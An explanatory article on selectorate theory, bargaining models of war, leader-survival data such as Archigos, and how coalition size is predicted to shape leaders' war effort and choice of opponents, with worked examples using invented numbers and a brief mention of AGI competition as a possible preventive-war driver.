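# Selectorate theory and how leaders' hold on office shapes decisions to start wars

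## Why theories of war look at leaders and not only at states

Selectorate theory starts from the assumption that leaders want to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone who has a recognised say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several other political scientists developed the theory from the 1990s onward and used it to explain economic policy as well as war. Its account of war is part of a wider body of work on how a decision to fight affects the leader who makes it, and how leaders behave when they foresee those effects.

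In the 1960s and 1970s, many scholars of international relations studied individual decision-makers, mostly through psychology and the workings of organisations. After Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), attention moved to the international system, and in the 1990s to the characteristics of states, above all whether they were democracies. Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza trace this history in *Introducing Archigos* and give a statistical reason for the renewed interest in leaders. A country's regime type, great-power status and borders hardly change from one decade to the next, so they explain little about why a war begins in one year rather than another. Leaders and their security in office vary far more.

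### The bargaining puzzle

Leader-centred theories build on a model that treats each state as a single actor. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war destroys lives and wealth, and that both sides know this beforehand. Both would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war ends in, and so keep what the fighting destroyed. An explanation of war therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing.

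Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 1 in total, and a settlement would give A a share x and B the rest. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of it, and each loses 0.05 from the war whether it wins or not. War is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.45 to each state. A prefers any share above 0.45 to fighting. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.45, which means any x below 0.55. Both would therefore accept any x from 0.45 to 0.55, and the width of that range, 0.10, equals their combined losses from war.

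In general the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is A's chance of winning and the c terms are the two sides' costs. If A's chance were 70 per cent instead of 50, the range would run from 0.65 to 0.75. Military strength determines where the range lies but not whether it exists. The costs are relative to the stakes, so two states with little to gain from beating each other have high costs even if neither expects much damage.

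For this result, Fearon needs to assume that there is a true probability that a given side would win, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the thing in dispute can be divided. He thinks the last assumption rarely fails by itself, since states can add money or other issues to a deal. Before the age of nationalism, princes bought, sold and partitioned land, and as late as 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

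The two sides can still fail to see the range if they disagree about the odds. If each believes it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects 0.55 from war, and no division of 1 gives both sides that much. Talking should resolve this disagreement, but each side has reasons to bluff about its strength and hide its plans. In early 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but it could not share what it knew without revealing how it meant to win, and the Russians would have had no reason to believe a mere announcement.

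Misjudgement of this kind does not account for every war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of Britain in 1939, where the government moved towards war as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. It had learned that it would rather fight him than satisfy him, and a theory in which better information always brings peace cannot explain that.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

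Two sides who agree on all the facts can still fail to reach a bargain if one of them is about to grow stronger. Suppose A and B divide a pie of size 1 every year, and a war would permanently destroy a tenth of it. If they fight now, at even odds, each can expect 0.45 a year, half of what is left. But both know that from next year A's chance of winning will be 70 per cent. A could then expect 0.63 a year from fighting (0.7 × 0.9) and will never settle for less, so B can count on at most 0.37 a year.

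A can offer B at most the whole pie this year in return for waiting. If B values each year's pie at nine tenths of the previous year's, waiting is worth about 4.3 to B and fighting now is worth 4.5, so B attacks. A would have promised B half the pie every year, which both prefer to war, but nothing would hold A to that promise once A was strong. This is a commitment problem, and an attack that arises from it is preventive because B uses force now expecting its rival to be stronger later.

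Powell's general condition is that, if both sides are patient enough, B fights whenever Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the pie that war destroys. If d is a tenth, a rise of just over eleven percentage points is enough. The speed of the change matters as much as its size, because the condition compares the shift in a single round of bargaining with what peace would save. A rise of twenty points spread evenly over four rounds would leave room for a deal.

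In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, even if it doesn't fear an invasion. His main example is 1914. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared a bolder Russian policy in the Balkans, which could have broken up Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but no one could have enforced the promise, and a stronger Russia would have had every reason to press its advantage. Berlin seems to have hoped at first that Russia would give way, so Fearon claims only that the preventive motive made German leaders much readier to risk a war that had other causes too. He also notes that a rising state can reduce its rival's fears by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they allowed one another compensating gains in territory.

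Powell adds a related case in which no shift in power is coming. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may come to prefer one war to paying indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of keeping ahead of the Soviet Union might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He apparently believed that deterrence would work, but its expense made him consider starting a war at a moment of America's choosing.

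Preemptive attacks can arise when striking first brings an advantage. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. If war destroys a tenth of what is in dispute and the sides are otherwise equal, no division is safe once a side's chance of winning is more than about eleven percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked, because each side would then need more than half to refrain from attacking. Powell shows that the mechanism is the same as in preventive war, since a side that chooses to talk gives the other the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

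A preemptive attacker believes the other side may strike very soon, whereas a preventive attacker may act years ahead, against a rival with no plan to attack anyone. Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of striking first, he finds none who thought one side would attack no matter how they settled the dispute. He thinks it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of acceptable deals, which makes other problems harder to resolve.

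Some analysts apply this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They expect that whichever of the United States and China had AGI first could put machine labour to work on weapons, intelligence and industry faster than the other could respond. That would be a large, rapid shift in power of the kind that makes bargains fail. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mostly because of the commitment problem. It calls such a war "pre-emptive", though in the usage above it would be preventive.

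### From the state to the leader

Models that treat a state as a single actor assume that whoever decides on war receives whatever the country receives, but no actual leader does. A president or party chief does not personally gain the territory or die in the trenches, but may well lose office over the result, and in some countries liberty or life as well. Fearon lists this as one of the standard explanations of war, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. He calls such mechanisms "very important empirically" but sets them aside because he asks whether war could happen without them.

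In one version, which Powell works out, state A has two factions, one in power and one out of power. The governing faction must give the other the minimum share of the country's resources that will dissuade it from a coup or a civil war, and it keeps the rest. Its probability of staying in power depends on whether it keeps the peace or fights and wins. If the country loses the war, both factions get nothing.

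An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that war still offers even odds and destroys a tenth of the pie, that the faction out of power gets a minimum of one fifth of A's share, and that the rulers have a 50 per cent chance of staying in power in peacetime and 90 per cent after a victory. A peaceful share x is then worth 0.5x to the rulers, because half the time they govern and keep four fifths of it, and half the time they are out of power and get one fifth. War is worth about 0.33 to them, even with an even chance of losing everything. They will therefore refuse any peaceful share below about two thirds, but B will concede no more than 0.55. War follows, although A as a country would do better with any share above 0.45 than by fighting. As Powell observes, a state that was a single actor would not fight here. The rulers cannot take the peaceful deal because their domestic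 rivals, once in power, would not compensate them for what they had lost.

The same calculation can give the opposite result. If even a victorious war would cut the rulers' chance of survival to 30 per cent, they would accept any share above about 0.34, and the range of possible deals would be wider than between two unified states. Concern for office can therefore make leaders more or less willing to fight, depending on how war affects their hold on it. The theories differ most sharply over whether democratic or autocratic leaders have more to lose from defeat. The value of office also matters. Rulers who had to share everything equally with their opponents would judge the war as the country does, and in selectorate theory how much a leader can keep depends on the size of the winning coalition.

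Leaders may also give less weight to the future than their countries do. In the earlier example of the growing rival, B attacks if it values each year's pie at nine tenths of the previous year's, but prefers to wait if it values it at eight tenths. A leader who expects to leave office before the rival's growing strength matters has some reason to leave the problem to a successor.

There is some direct evidence that it matters who the leaders are. Goemans and colleagues re-examined 122 crises, compiled by the political scientist Christopher Gelpi, between pairs of states that had clashed before. Gelpi had found that an earlier settlement made the challenging state more likely to comply or to seek a compromise. Goemans and colleagues found that this held only where the two leaders had dealt with each other before. They present the pattern as suggestive and do not claim to have explained it,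 but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that countries make and keep agreements regardless of who governs them.

### How researchers measure a leader's survival

To test whether war makes leaders lose office, researchers need to know who governed each country, when, and how each leader left. Earlier lists had gaps and sometimes showed a country with two rulers at once. Goemans and colleagues built the Archigos dataset to replace them. Its first published version covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and a later version on the University of Rochester's *Archigos* page runs to the end of 2015. Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Codebook*, describe a newer dataset on leaders' survival that begins in 1789.

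Archigos records one effective leader for each country at each moment, the person who exercised power. This is the prime minister in parliamentary systems, the president in presidential and mixed systems, and generally the head of the party in communist states. Archigos makes exceptions when the person in that office did not hold real power. For example, it lists Rafael Trujillo as ruler of the Dominican Republic from 1938 to 1942, when someone else was president.

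The Archigos dataset records how each leader entered and left office. Regular exits include elections, term limits and voluntary retirement. Irregular exits break the country's rules, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination. Natural death and direct removal by a foreign state have separate codes. The code for foreign removal is narrow, so Salvador Allende in Chile and Mohammad Mossadeq in Iran are coded as removed irregularly by domestic forces, whatever part other governments played. Archigos also records each leader's fate a year after leaving office: no punishment, exile, prison or death.

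Leaders' time in office varies widely. The median was 729 days, about two years, but a few very long tenures raised the mean to just over four years. Five per cent of leaders left office within three weeks, and another five per cent governed for more than 16 years. The average is a poor summary because tenures are so uneven and because some leaders were still in power when the data ended.

Hazard models deal with both difficulties. The hazard of losing office is the chance that a leader who is in office at the start of a period will be gone by the end of it. If 100 leaders take office together and 20 fall in the first year, the hazard for that year is 20 per cent. If 8 of the remaining 80 fall in the second year, it is 10 per cent. A leader who is still in office when the records end counts as a survivor for every year up to that point. The model then estimates how the hazard changes with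 circumstances such as a lost war or a recession. If defeat multiplied the hazard by 1.5, to take an invented figure, a leader with a 10 per cent risk of losing office in a given year would instead face a risk of about 15 per cent.

In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans use a competing-risks model, which estimates a separate hazard for each way a leader can leave office. The same event can affect these hazards differently. For example, a victory may make a coup less likely by keeping the generals loyal, but it does not change a term limit.

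None of these methods solves the problem that leaders choose many of their wars. If leaders fight mainly when they expect to win, or when they are about to lose office anyway, then their survival in office reflects those choices as well as the effects of war. In an earlier study, Chiozza and Goemans tried to separate the two by estimating in two stages, since the danger of losing office may affect whether a leader starts a crisis, and the crisis in turn affects that danger.

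## How the size of a leader's coalition determines what the leader must deliver

A hazard model can show that leaders lose office more often after some events than after others, but explaining who removes them and why requires a theory. In selectorate theory, a leader falls when too many members of the winning coalition would rather risk backing someone else. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) sets out the basic model, and *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), a book by the same four political scientists, applies it to taxation, corruption, economic growth and war.

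The model reduces a political system to two numbers, the size of the selectorate (S) and the number of people whose support the leader needs (W). In a mass democracy the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state it may be the party's members, and under military rule it may be the officers senior enough to help install or remove a leader. W depends on how the country chooses its leaders. Where two parties compete for single-member seats, a prime minister needs about half the votes in about half the seats, or roughly a quarter of the voters. In an autocracy W may be a few dozen generals or party officials.

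### Public and private goods

Leaders reward their supporters with public and private goods. Public goods, such as national security and the rule of law, benefit everyone in the country, including people who oppose the leader. Private goods, such as monopolies, kickbacks or access to shops that sell scarce imports, go only to the coalition. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a leader has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to every resident. A leader who needs 10 supporters does better to give each of them $100. A leader who needs 100 supporters could give them only $10 each, so they would prefer the public good. With 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each supporter.

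Most policies combine public and private goods. A defence budget protects the whole country, but a government can give the contracts to friends who overcharge instead of awarding them by open bidding. The political scientist Robert Bates described how many African governments bought crops from all farmers at less than the world price, then gave some of them cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. A government could reserve these subsidies for its supporters, whereas a better crop price would have helped every farmer.

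Proponents of the theory often cite Leopold II. While he was king of Belgium, from 1865 to 1909, the country gave all men the vote and workers the right to strike. He also owned the Congo personally and answered to almost nobody there, and his agents enforced rubber quotas by killing and mutilating people. The contrast fits the theory, but one ruler's record is not enough to separate the effect of coalition size from that of colonial racism.

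### How a leader holds off a challenger

In the model, a leader and a challenger compete in rounds, which one can think of as years. Each year the government has a fixed sum to spend. The leader names a coalition, announces how much he will spend on public goods and on private rewards for each member, and keeps the rest. The challenger then names a rival coalition and makes his own offer, and the members of the selectorate choose between them. The challenger can take over only if fewer than W supporters stay loyal to the leader and at least W support the challenger.

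Each member of the selectorate also has some personal tie to each contender, such as friendship or shared ideology. Everyone knows who is close to the sitting leader, but nobody learns who is close to the challenger until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people he favours, and he cannot commit beforehand to keeping those who put him there. A rising state has a similar commitment problem with a declining one. Anyone who defects to the challenger therefore has only a W/S chance of a lasting place in the new coalition.

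An example with invented numbers shows how much this protects the leader. Suppose the government has 100 a year and provides only private rewards, and people value each year's rewards at nine tenths of the previous year's. The selectorate has 1,000 members and the leader needs the support of 10. The challenger's best offer is to give away the whole 100 in his first year, or 10 per supporter. After that he will pay what any established leader pays, and each of his original supporters has a one in a hundred chance of receiving it. The leader can match this offer by paying each supporter about 1.01 a year. Over the years that is worth about 10.09, which equals the challenger's 10 plus about 0.09 for the chance of later payments. The leader therefore spends about 10 of the 100 each year and keeps about 90.

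A leader who needs 500 of the same 1,000 people must spend about 18, because a defector has an even chance of keeping a place. The gap between the two leaders widens once they also provide public goods, because a defector who is left out of the coalition still enjoys those and loses only the private rewards. If all rewards were public, a defector would lose nothing by being left out, and the leader would have to spend the full 100 to match the challenger.

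In general, leaving personal ties aside, the leader must spend the amount e that satisfies

(1 − δW/S) v(e) = (1 − δ) v(R) + δ(1 − W/S) u(e)

R is the whole budget, and δ is the weight people give to next year relative to this one. The value of spending e is v(e) to a coalition member and u(e) to someone outside. Patience helps the leader because the leader's advantage lies in future rewards. If people valued next year's rewards only half as much as this year's, the leader who needs 10 supporters would have to spend about 50 instead of 10.

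### The loyalty norm

Supporters are most loyal when W is small and S is large. A small W makes a place in the coalition valuable, and a large S makes it hard to regain. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors call this the loyalty norm, although it rests on self-interest rather than duty. It is strongest in autocracies that give many people a nominal say, such as a one-party state with a mass membership. It is weaker in a monarchy or a junta, where few people are eligible for the coalition and a defector has a fair chance of joining the next one. In a democracy, W and S are both large, so coalition members get little that other citizens do not.

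Leaders should therefore prefer a small coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S), while people outside the coalition should want W to be large, both in absolute terms and relative to S. Coalition members do well when W and S are both small, because each gets a large private reward and the leader has to work to keep them. They can also do well when W is very large, because leaders then have to spend much more. They do worst in between, which is why Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, expect systems with middle-sized coalitions to be the least stable.

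In the basic model a sitting leader can always match the challenger, so no leader ever falls. To draw conclusions about tenure, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add the conjecture that a leader who keeps more money in ordinary years has more to spend on supporters in a crisis. They predict that leaders with small coalitions last longer, which fits the broad record. According to a review of *The Logic of Political Survival* from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, autocrats stay in office roughly twice as long as democratic leaders.

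Later versions of the theory drop the assumption that a new leader learns immediately whom to trust. In *Political Life Cycles* (2026), Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita assume that leaders gradually identify and replace unreliable supporters. Suppose a new leader would want to keep half the coalition and has a one in five chance each year of identifying any particular member of the other half. A supporter's risk of dismissal is then 10 per cent in the first year but only about 2 per cent after ten years. Fidel Castro's first cabinet illustrates the early risk. Two of its 21 ministers were gone by the end of 1959, and Castro replaced four more the following year.

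As the remaining coalition members grow more secure, the leader can give them less. In data on 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, Melnick and colleagues found that leaders provided fewer public goods the longer they governed, and that private goods made up a larger share of what they provided. These effects were small compared with the differences between large and small coalitions.

Loyalty also depends on supporters believing that the leader will last. Robert Mugabe kept the backing of Zimbabwe's army and elite for 37 years while the economy collapsed. According to Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, these supporters turned on him when his health failed and they feared that his wife would succeed him.

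### When supporters keep a leader after a war

Debs and Goemans (2010), in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, restate the theory's prediction about war as a single condition. Members of the coalition keep the leader if

(1 − g)R/W + m + V(z) ≥ c + R/S

The left-hand side is what a supporter gets from the incumbent. R is the state's resources, and g is the war effort, the share of R that the leader diverts from supporters to fighting. The W members of the coalition split the remainder, (1 − g)R. The term m is the leader's performance on everything else, and V(z) is the value of the war's outcome z, positive for a victory and negative for a defeat.

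The right-hand side is what the supporter expects from a challenger, where c is the challenger's expected quality. A defector has a W/S chance of joining the new coalition, and a place there is worth R/W, so the expected private reward is W/S × R/W, or R/S.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that R = 100, S = 1,000 and g = 0.2, and that supporters expect the challenger to be as good as the incumbent, so m = c. If W = 10, each supporter receives 8 from the incumbent and expects 0.1 from the challenger, an advantage of 7.9 for the incumbent. If W = 500, each receives 0.16 and still expects 0.1, so the advantage is 0.06. A defeat that everyone values at −0.5 would therefore remove a leader who needs 500 supporters but not one who needs 10. The table also includes a junta, in which 20 people are eligible and the leader needs 10 of them.

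| System (invented numbers) | W | S | Advantage before the war's outcome | Advantage after a defeat worth −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junta | 10 | 20 | 3 | 2.5 |
| One-party state | 10 | 1,000 | 7.9 | 7.4 |
| Democracy | 500 | 1,000 | 0.06 | −0.44 |

With S at 1,000, this defeat would topple any leader who needs more than about 133 supporters. The one-party leader would lose the coalition's support only after a defeat worth less than −7.9. The democratic leader is just as vulnerable to a good challenger, because even without a war, supporters could switch to anyone they expect to be better by more than 0.06. By the same arithmetic, the theory predicts that democratic leaders will fight harder once at war and choose weaker opponents.

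Two assumptions in the condition favour this result. First, it counts the war's outcome only in the value of keeping the incumbent, although a new leader cannot undo a defeat. Supporters who looked only to the future would ignore a lost war unless they took it as a sign of how the leader would perform later. Second, it assumes that defeat hurts each supporter no more than any other citizen. Generals who lose their army, or officials whom an occupying power would arrest, may put the value of the same defeat far below −0.5.

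The condition doesn't include the confidence that kept Mugabe in power, either. If defeat convinces some members of a small coalition that the leader will lose power, the others have less reason to wait for payments that may never arrive. The condition also omits what happens to leaders after they lose office, which matters a great deal in Debs and Goemans's rival theory.

### How researchers measure W and S

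The model's W and S are numbers of people, but nobody has counted the people each leader depends on, so researchers infer both from institutions. The index in *The Logic of Political Survival* relied heavily on Polity, a dataset that scores how democratic countries are. A country gained points on W for having a civilian government, open and competitive selection of its chief executive, and competition between organised political groups. Its score on S depended on whether it had a legislature and whether that legislature was elected.

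A mass democracy scored at the top on both S (selectorate size) and W (winning coalition size). A junta that had closed the legislature scored at or near the bottom on both. A one-party state could get the highest score on S by holding elections to a powerless assembly, but it scored lower on W.

This index gave W only five possible values and S only three. Its designers called it "crude and primitive" but thought it good enough to show broad tendencies. However, W and W/S had a correlation of 0.99, so researchers could not tell from the data whether the loyalty norm has any effect beyond that of coalition size.

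Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old measure of W with one based on the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), which surveys country experts about political institutions since 1789. The new index combines four components:

- how independent the body that runs elections is
- how independent opposition parties are of the government
- how hard it is to form a party
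- whether succession runs through a family, the military or a single party

The index converts each component into standard deviations above or below the average for all countries and years, takes the mean of the four, and rescales the result so that the lowest value on record is 0 and the highest is 1. For example, if the lowest mean on record were −2 and the highest 1.5, a one-party state with a mean of −1.5 would score 0.5/3.5, or about 0.14, and a democracy with a mean of 1 would score 3/3.5, or about 0.86.

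Because the succession component counts only the strongest of the three kinds of closed succession, a junta and a one-party state can receive the same low mark on it. If both also ban opposition parties, both score near 0, whereas a regime that tolerates a weak opposition scores in the middle. The index therefore separates democracies from autocracies in much finer steps than before but does little to distinguish one closed autocracy from another. There is also no matching measure of S, which selectorate theory uses to distinguish a junta from a mass party.

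A score of 0.14 doesn't mean that the leader needs 14 per cent of the population or of the selectorate, so it can't serve as W in the retention condition. To show that the index works, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared how well it and eight common indicators of regime type account for 30 measures of the public and private goods that governments provide.

In *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, Bormann, Hug and a co-author propose measuring the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W) as actual shares of the population. The selectorate includes every ethnic group that does not suffer political discrimination, and the winning coalition includes the groups represented in government. In a country with groups of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, where the smallest suffers discrimination and the largest governs alone, S would be 80 per cent and W 50 per cent. This measure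 suits countries whose politics follows ethnic lines, but it would assign a huge coalition to an autocrat from a majority group even if a dozen officers could remove him.

Leaders can change W, the size of their winning coalition, though all these measures treat it as given. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimated each country's yearly risk of a revolution and of a coup, then measured how W changed from the year before to two years after. Their results fit the theory's prediction that leaders widen the coalition when the public is the main danger and purge it when insiders are. A finding that leaders with small coalitions survive may therefore partly reflect leaders who shrank their coalitions in order to survive.

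### Whether W measures anything besides democracy

The original measure of winning coalition size, W, was built mainly from Polity data, which are also a standard measure of democracy. W's correlation with democracy was about 0.8, and critics asked whether it measured anything else. *The Logic of Political Survival* reported that W still predicted government policy after controlling for democracy. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008) re-ran the tests in the book's two central chapters and concluded that they had not successfully controlled for democracy.

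Clarke and Stone object to a step called residualization. When a regression includes both W and democracy, the variation they share cannot be attributed to either one, so the regression estimates each effect from the variation unique to that variable. The book's tests instead used W and S to predict democracy, then controlled only for the part of democracy that W and S did not predict. This attributed all the shared variation to W. Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for W is identical to the one obtained by leaving democracy out of the test.

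The error was large in the book's test on national savings, which put the effect of moving from the smallest coalition to the largest at +12.64. In the data, that move was associated with a rise of 1.01 in democracy and 3.69 in the logarithm of national income. Each unit of democracy lowered savings by 7.74, and each unit of log income raised them by 6.24. The book's method attributed both effects to coalition size, which added about −7.8 and +23.0 to the estimate, or 15.2 in all. Without them, the effect of coalition size is −2.58, which is not statistically significant. The theory predicts that governments with large coalitions spend more, but correcting the estimate for government spending changed it from +2.32 to −4.47.

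Of the 70 estimates that Clarke and Stone re-ran, 28 lost statistical significance and another 5 stayed significant but with the opposite sign. The book's method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book counts peace as a public good that large coalitions should provide, and its estimates for war were among those that changed sign. When Clarke and Stone tried a different measure of W/S, they found two significant results in the theory's favour and ten against it.

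Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of residualization but not the critics' conclusion. They ran new tests without residualization, controlling for the elements of democracy that are not part of winning coalition size (W). W had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public and private goods. It explained more than the other elements of democracy for 25 of the 31.

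The two sides disagree partly about what counts as a fair test. If democracy is a separate cause that happens to accompany large coalitions, a test must control for all of it. But if a large coalition is one of the things that make a country democratic, controlling for democracy as a whole removes part of the effect under study. Morrow and colleagues have a good case for separating coalition size (W) from the rest of democracy, but their result then depends on which features of democracy they count as part of W. Most of the dispute concerns what governments provide, and evidence that large coalitions bring better public services would not by itself show that defeat in war causes their leaders to lose office.

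### Whether the theory fits autocracies

Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the selectorate and the winning coalition mean much where formal institutions for replacing leaders are absent or have no real effect. In a democracy, electoral law fixes roughly how many votes a leader needs, but a dictatorship may have a written procedure that nobody follows, and the people who could actually remove the ruler may change from year to year. Gallagher and Hanson also criticise how the theory's proponents measure the two groups.

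The newer index partly addresses the complaint about measurement, since it distinguishes thousands of levels of W instead of five. But all four of its components describe institutions, including electoral bodies and opposition parties, so it is little help in identifying who matters inside a regime that has neither.

The model also assumes that all coalition members are equal and that each considers only their own rewards. In practice, the commander of the capital's garrison counts for more than a provincial official, and ten powerful people can plot together more easily than a thousand. Knutsen and co-authors argue in a 2025 paper, reviewed in a V-Dem policy brief, that a regime's survival depends on the diversity of its support coalition as well as its size.

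Small-coalition governments have sometimes provided public goods on a large scale, as the Soviet Union did with free health care and education. The basic model does not easily explain this because the only threat it includes is a rival seeking the coalition's support. Melnick and colleagues add the possibility of a popular revolt, which gives even a dictator a reason to spend on people outside the coalition.

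Extensions like this help explain how autocrats spend money, but they do not show how many people a particular autocrat depends on. With the invented numbers used earlier, a leader who needs 25 supporters keeps office after a defeat worth −0.5, while one who needs 200 loses it. An observer who cannot tell whether a one-party leader depends on a politburo of 25 or a central committee of 200 therefore could not use the condition to predict whether that leader would stay in office after losing a war.

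## Why large-coalition leaders are predicted to fight harder and choose weaker opponents

Selectorate theory's account of war grew out of an attempt to explain the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely or never go to war with one another. Dean Babst published the first statistical work on the subject in 1964. Most studies since then, including recent ones with updated data and newer statistical methods, have found the pattern robust, according to the Stanford CDDRL research brief *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2026). *Political Competition and the Initiation of International Conflict* (2017) notes that scholars have proposed competing explanations for the pattern but have not reached a consensus.

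One older explanation is that voters bear the costs of war and therefore restrain their leaders, but this alone would make democracies fight less with everyone. Fearon (2008) points out in *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* that most studies find a democracy and an autocracy at least as likely to fight each other as two autocracies are. Another explanation is that democracies carry their domestic habits of compromise into foreign policy, but this does not easily account for their colonial conquests or their covert operations against other elected governments. *Selectorate theory*, a set of university course notes, attributes these last two objections to the theory's founders.

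Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, set out to explain eight regularities with one model:

- Democracies almost never fight wars against each other.
- They do fight wars against non-democracies.
- They win a disproportionate share of the wars they fight.
- When two democracies have a dispute, they are more likely than other pairs to settle it peacefully.
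- Democracies start wars against autocracies more often than autocracies start wars against democracies.
- In the wars they start, democracies lose fewer lives and finish sooner.
- States in transition to democracy seem more likely to fight than stable regimes.
- Powerful democracies seem more constrained from going to war than smaller ones.

In the model, states A and B have a dispute. A's leader chooses between war and a negotiated settlement and, in the case of war, decides how much of the state's resources to spend on it. B's leader sees this choice and responds. If the two states fight, each side's chance of winning depends on its existing military strength and on how much each leader spends. Victory benefits everyone in the winning country, and the costs of fighting fall on everyone. After the dispute, the members of each winning coalition decide whether to keep their leader or back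 a challenger. Both leaders anticipate that decision when making their choices.

### War effort

A leader who spends more on a war has less left for supporters. In the earlier example, the state has 100 units of resources. Raising the war effort from 20 to 30 per cent of them reduces each supporter's share by 1 unit if the leader needs 10 supporters, and by 0.02 units if the leader needs 500.

Suppose the extra spending raises the chance of victory from 50 to 70 per cent, and every citizen values victory at 0.5 and defeat at −0.5. Each supporter can then expect to gain 0.2 from the extra effort. For the 500 supporters that is ten times what it costs them, but for the 10 it is only a fifth of the cost. In general, extra effort is worth more to supporters than it costs them if

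Δp × v > Δg × R/W

where Δp is the increase in the chance of victory, v is the difference in value between victory and defeat, and Δg is the increase in the share of resources R that goes to the war. With these numbers, supporters benefit from the extra effort if the coalition has more than 50 members.

The leaders' own interests favour the same choices. Before the outcome of the war, the democratic leader in the example has an advantage of 0.06 over a challenger, which the extra spending cuts to 0.04. With either advantage, the leader keeps office after a victory and loses it after a defeat, so spending the extra 10 raises the leader's chance of survival from 50 to 70 per cent. The one-party leader has an advantage of 7.9, which the extra spending cuts to 6.9, and would stay in office whether the country won or lost. The extra spending would therefore reduce the rewards that keep this leader's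 supporters loyal without making the leader more secure.

Greater effort gives large-coalition states a military advantage. If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of total war spending, a democracy that committed 40 per cent of its resources would be as likely to win as an autocracy twice as rich that committed 20 per cent. Potential attackers can foresee this, so the theory predicts they will avoid attacking democracies.

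Proponents of the theory find the same contrast in two pieces of advice about war. Sun Tzu, who wrote for a ruler with a small coalition, told commanders not to raise a second levy of troops and to reward soldiers from what they captured. In 1984 Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, argued that the United States should fight only for vital interests and, when it did fight, commit enough force to win.

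An autocrat who realises during a war that defeat would bring down the regime has as much reason as a democrat to spend heavily. In 1943, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union each put more than half of their national income into the war, a larger share than the United States did. The theory can explain their effort by what defeat would have meant for Hitler, Stalin and the people around them, but this explanation makes it harder to predict which autocrats will try hard.

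### Choosing opponents

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win, because defeat is more likely to cost them their office. Adding a second kind of uncertainty to the example shows how this works. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a strong challenger will appear, whom supporters expect to do better than the leader by 0.3. Otherwise they expect the challenger to do equally well. The table shows the leader's advantage over an equally good challenger and the resulting chance of keeping office. The leader spends 20 per cent of resources on the war in wartime and nothing in peacetime.

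| Outcome (invented numbers) | Democratic leader, W = 500: advantage | Chance of keeping office | One-party leader, W = 10: advantage | Chance of keeping office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace on existing terms | 0.10 | 70% | 9.90 | 100% |
| Victory | 0.56 | 100% | 8.40 | 100% |
| Defeat | −0.44 | 0% | 7.40 | 100% |

Victory would keep the democratic leader in office even against a strong challenger. But the leader's chance of keeping office after a war equals the chance of winning it, compared with 70 per cent in peace. This leader should therefore fight only if the chance of winning is above 70 per cent. The one-party leader keeps office in all three cases and can decide on other grounds, such as what the war might bring in or cost.

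Suppose both states are democracies. If A's chance of winning is above 70 per cent, then B's is below 30, so B's leader would much rather have peace. If the two are evenly matched, neither leader wants a war. At least one side therefore always prefers a settlement. Both also know that the other would fight hard, so a war between them would consume a lot of resources.

When a democracy confronts a small-coalition state, neither leader may have a strong reason to avoid war. A democratic leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning gains from fighting, and an autocrat who expects to stay in office after a defeat has less reason to give way. The theory therefore predicts that democracies will attack weak autocracies, and it offers an explanation of colonial wars that does not depend on democratic values. It also predicts that a weak democracy facing a stronger one will usually back down before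 the fighting starts.

The 70 per cent threshold also depends on how secure the leader is in peacetime. If a strong challenger were almost certain to appear, a democratic leader would have almost no chance of staying in office without a victory and would do better to fight even at poor odds. The theory's proponents accept this exception. A democratic leader's willingness to take risks therefore depends on domestic politics as well as the military balance, and coalition size alone isn't enough to predict it.

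### Private gains from victory

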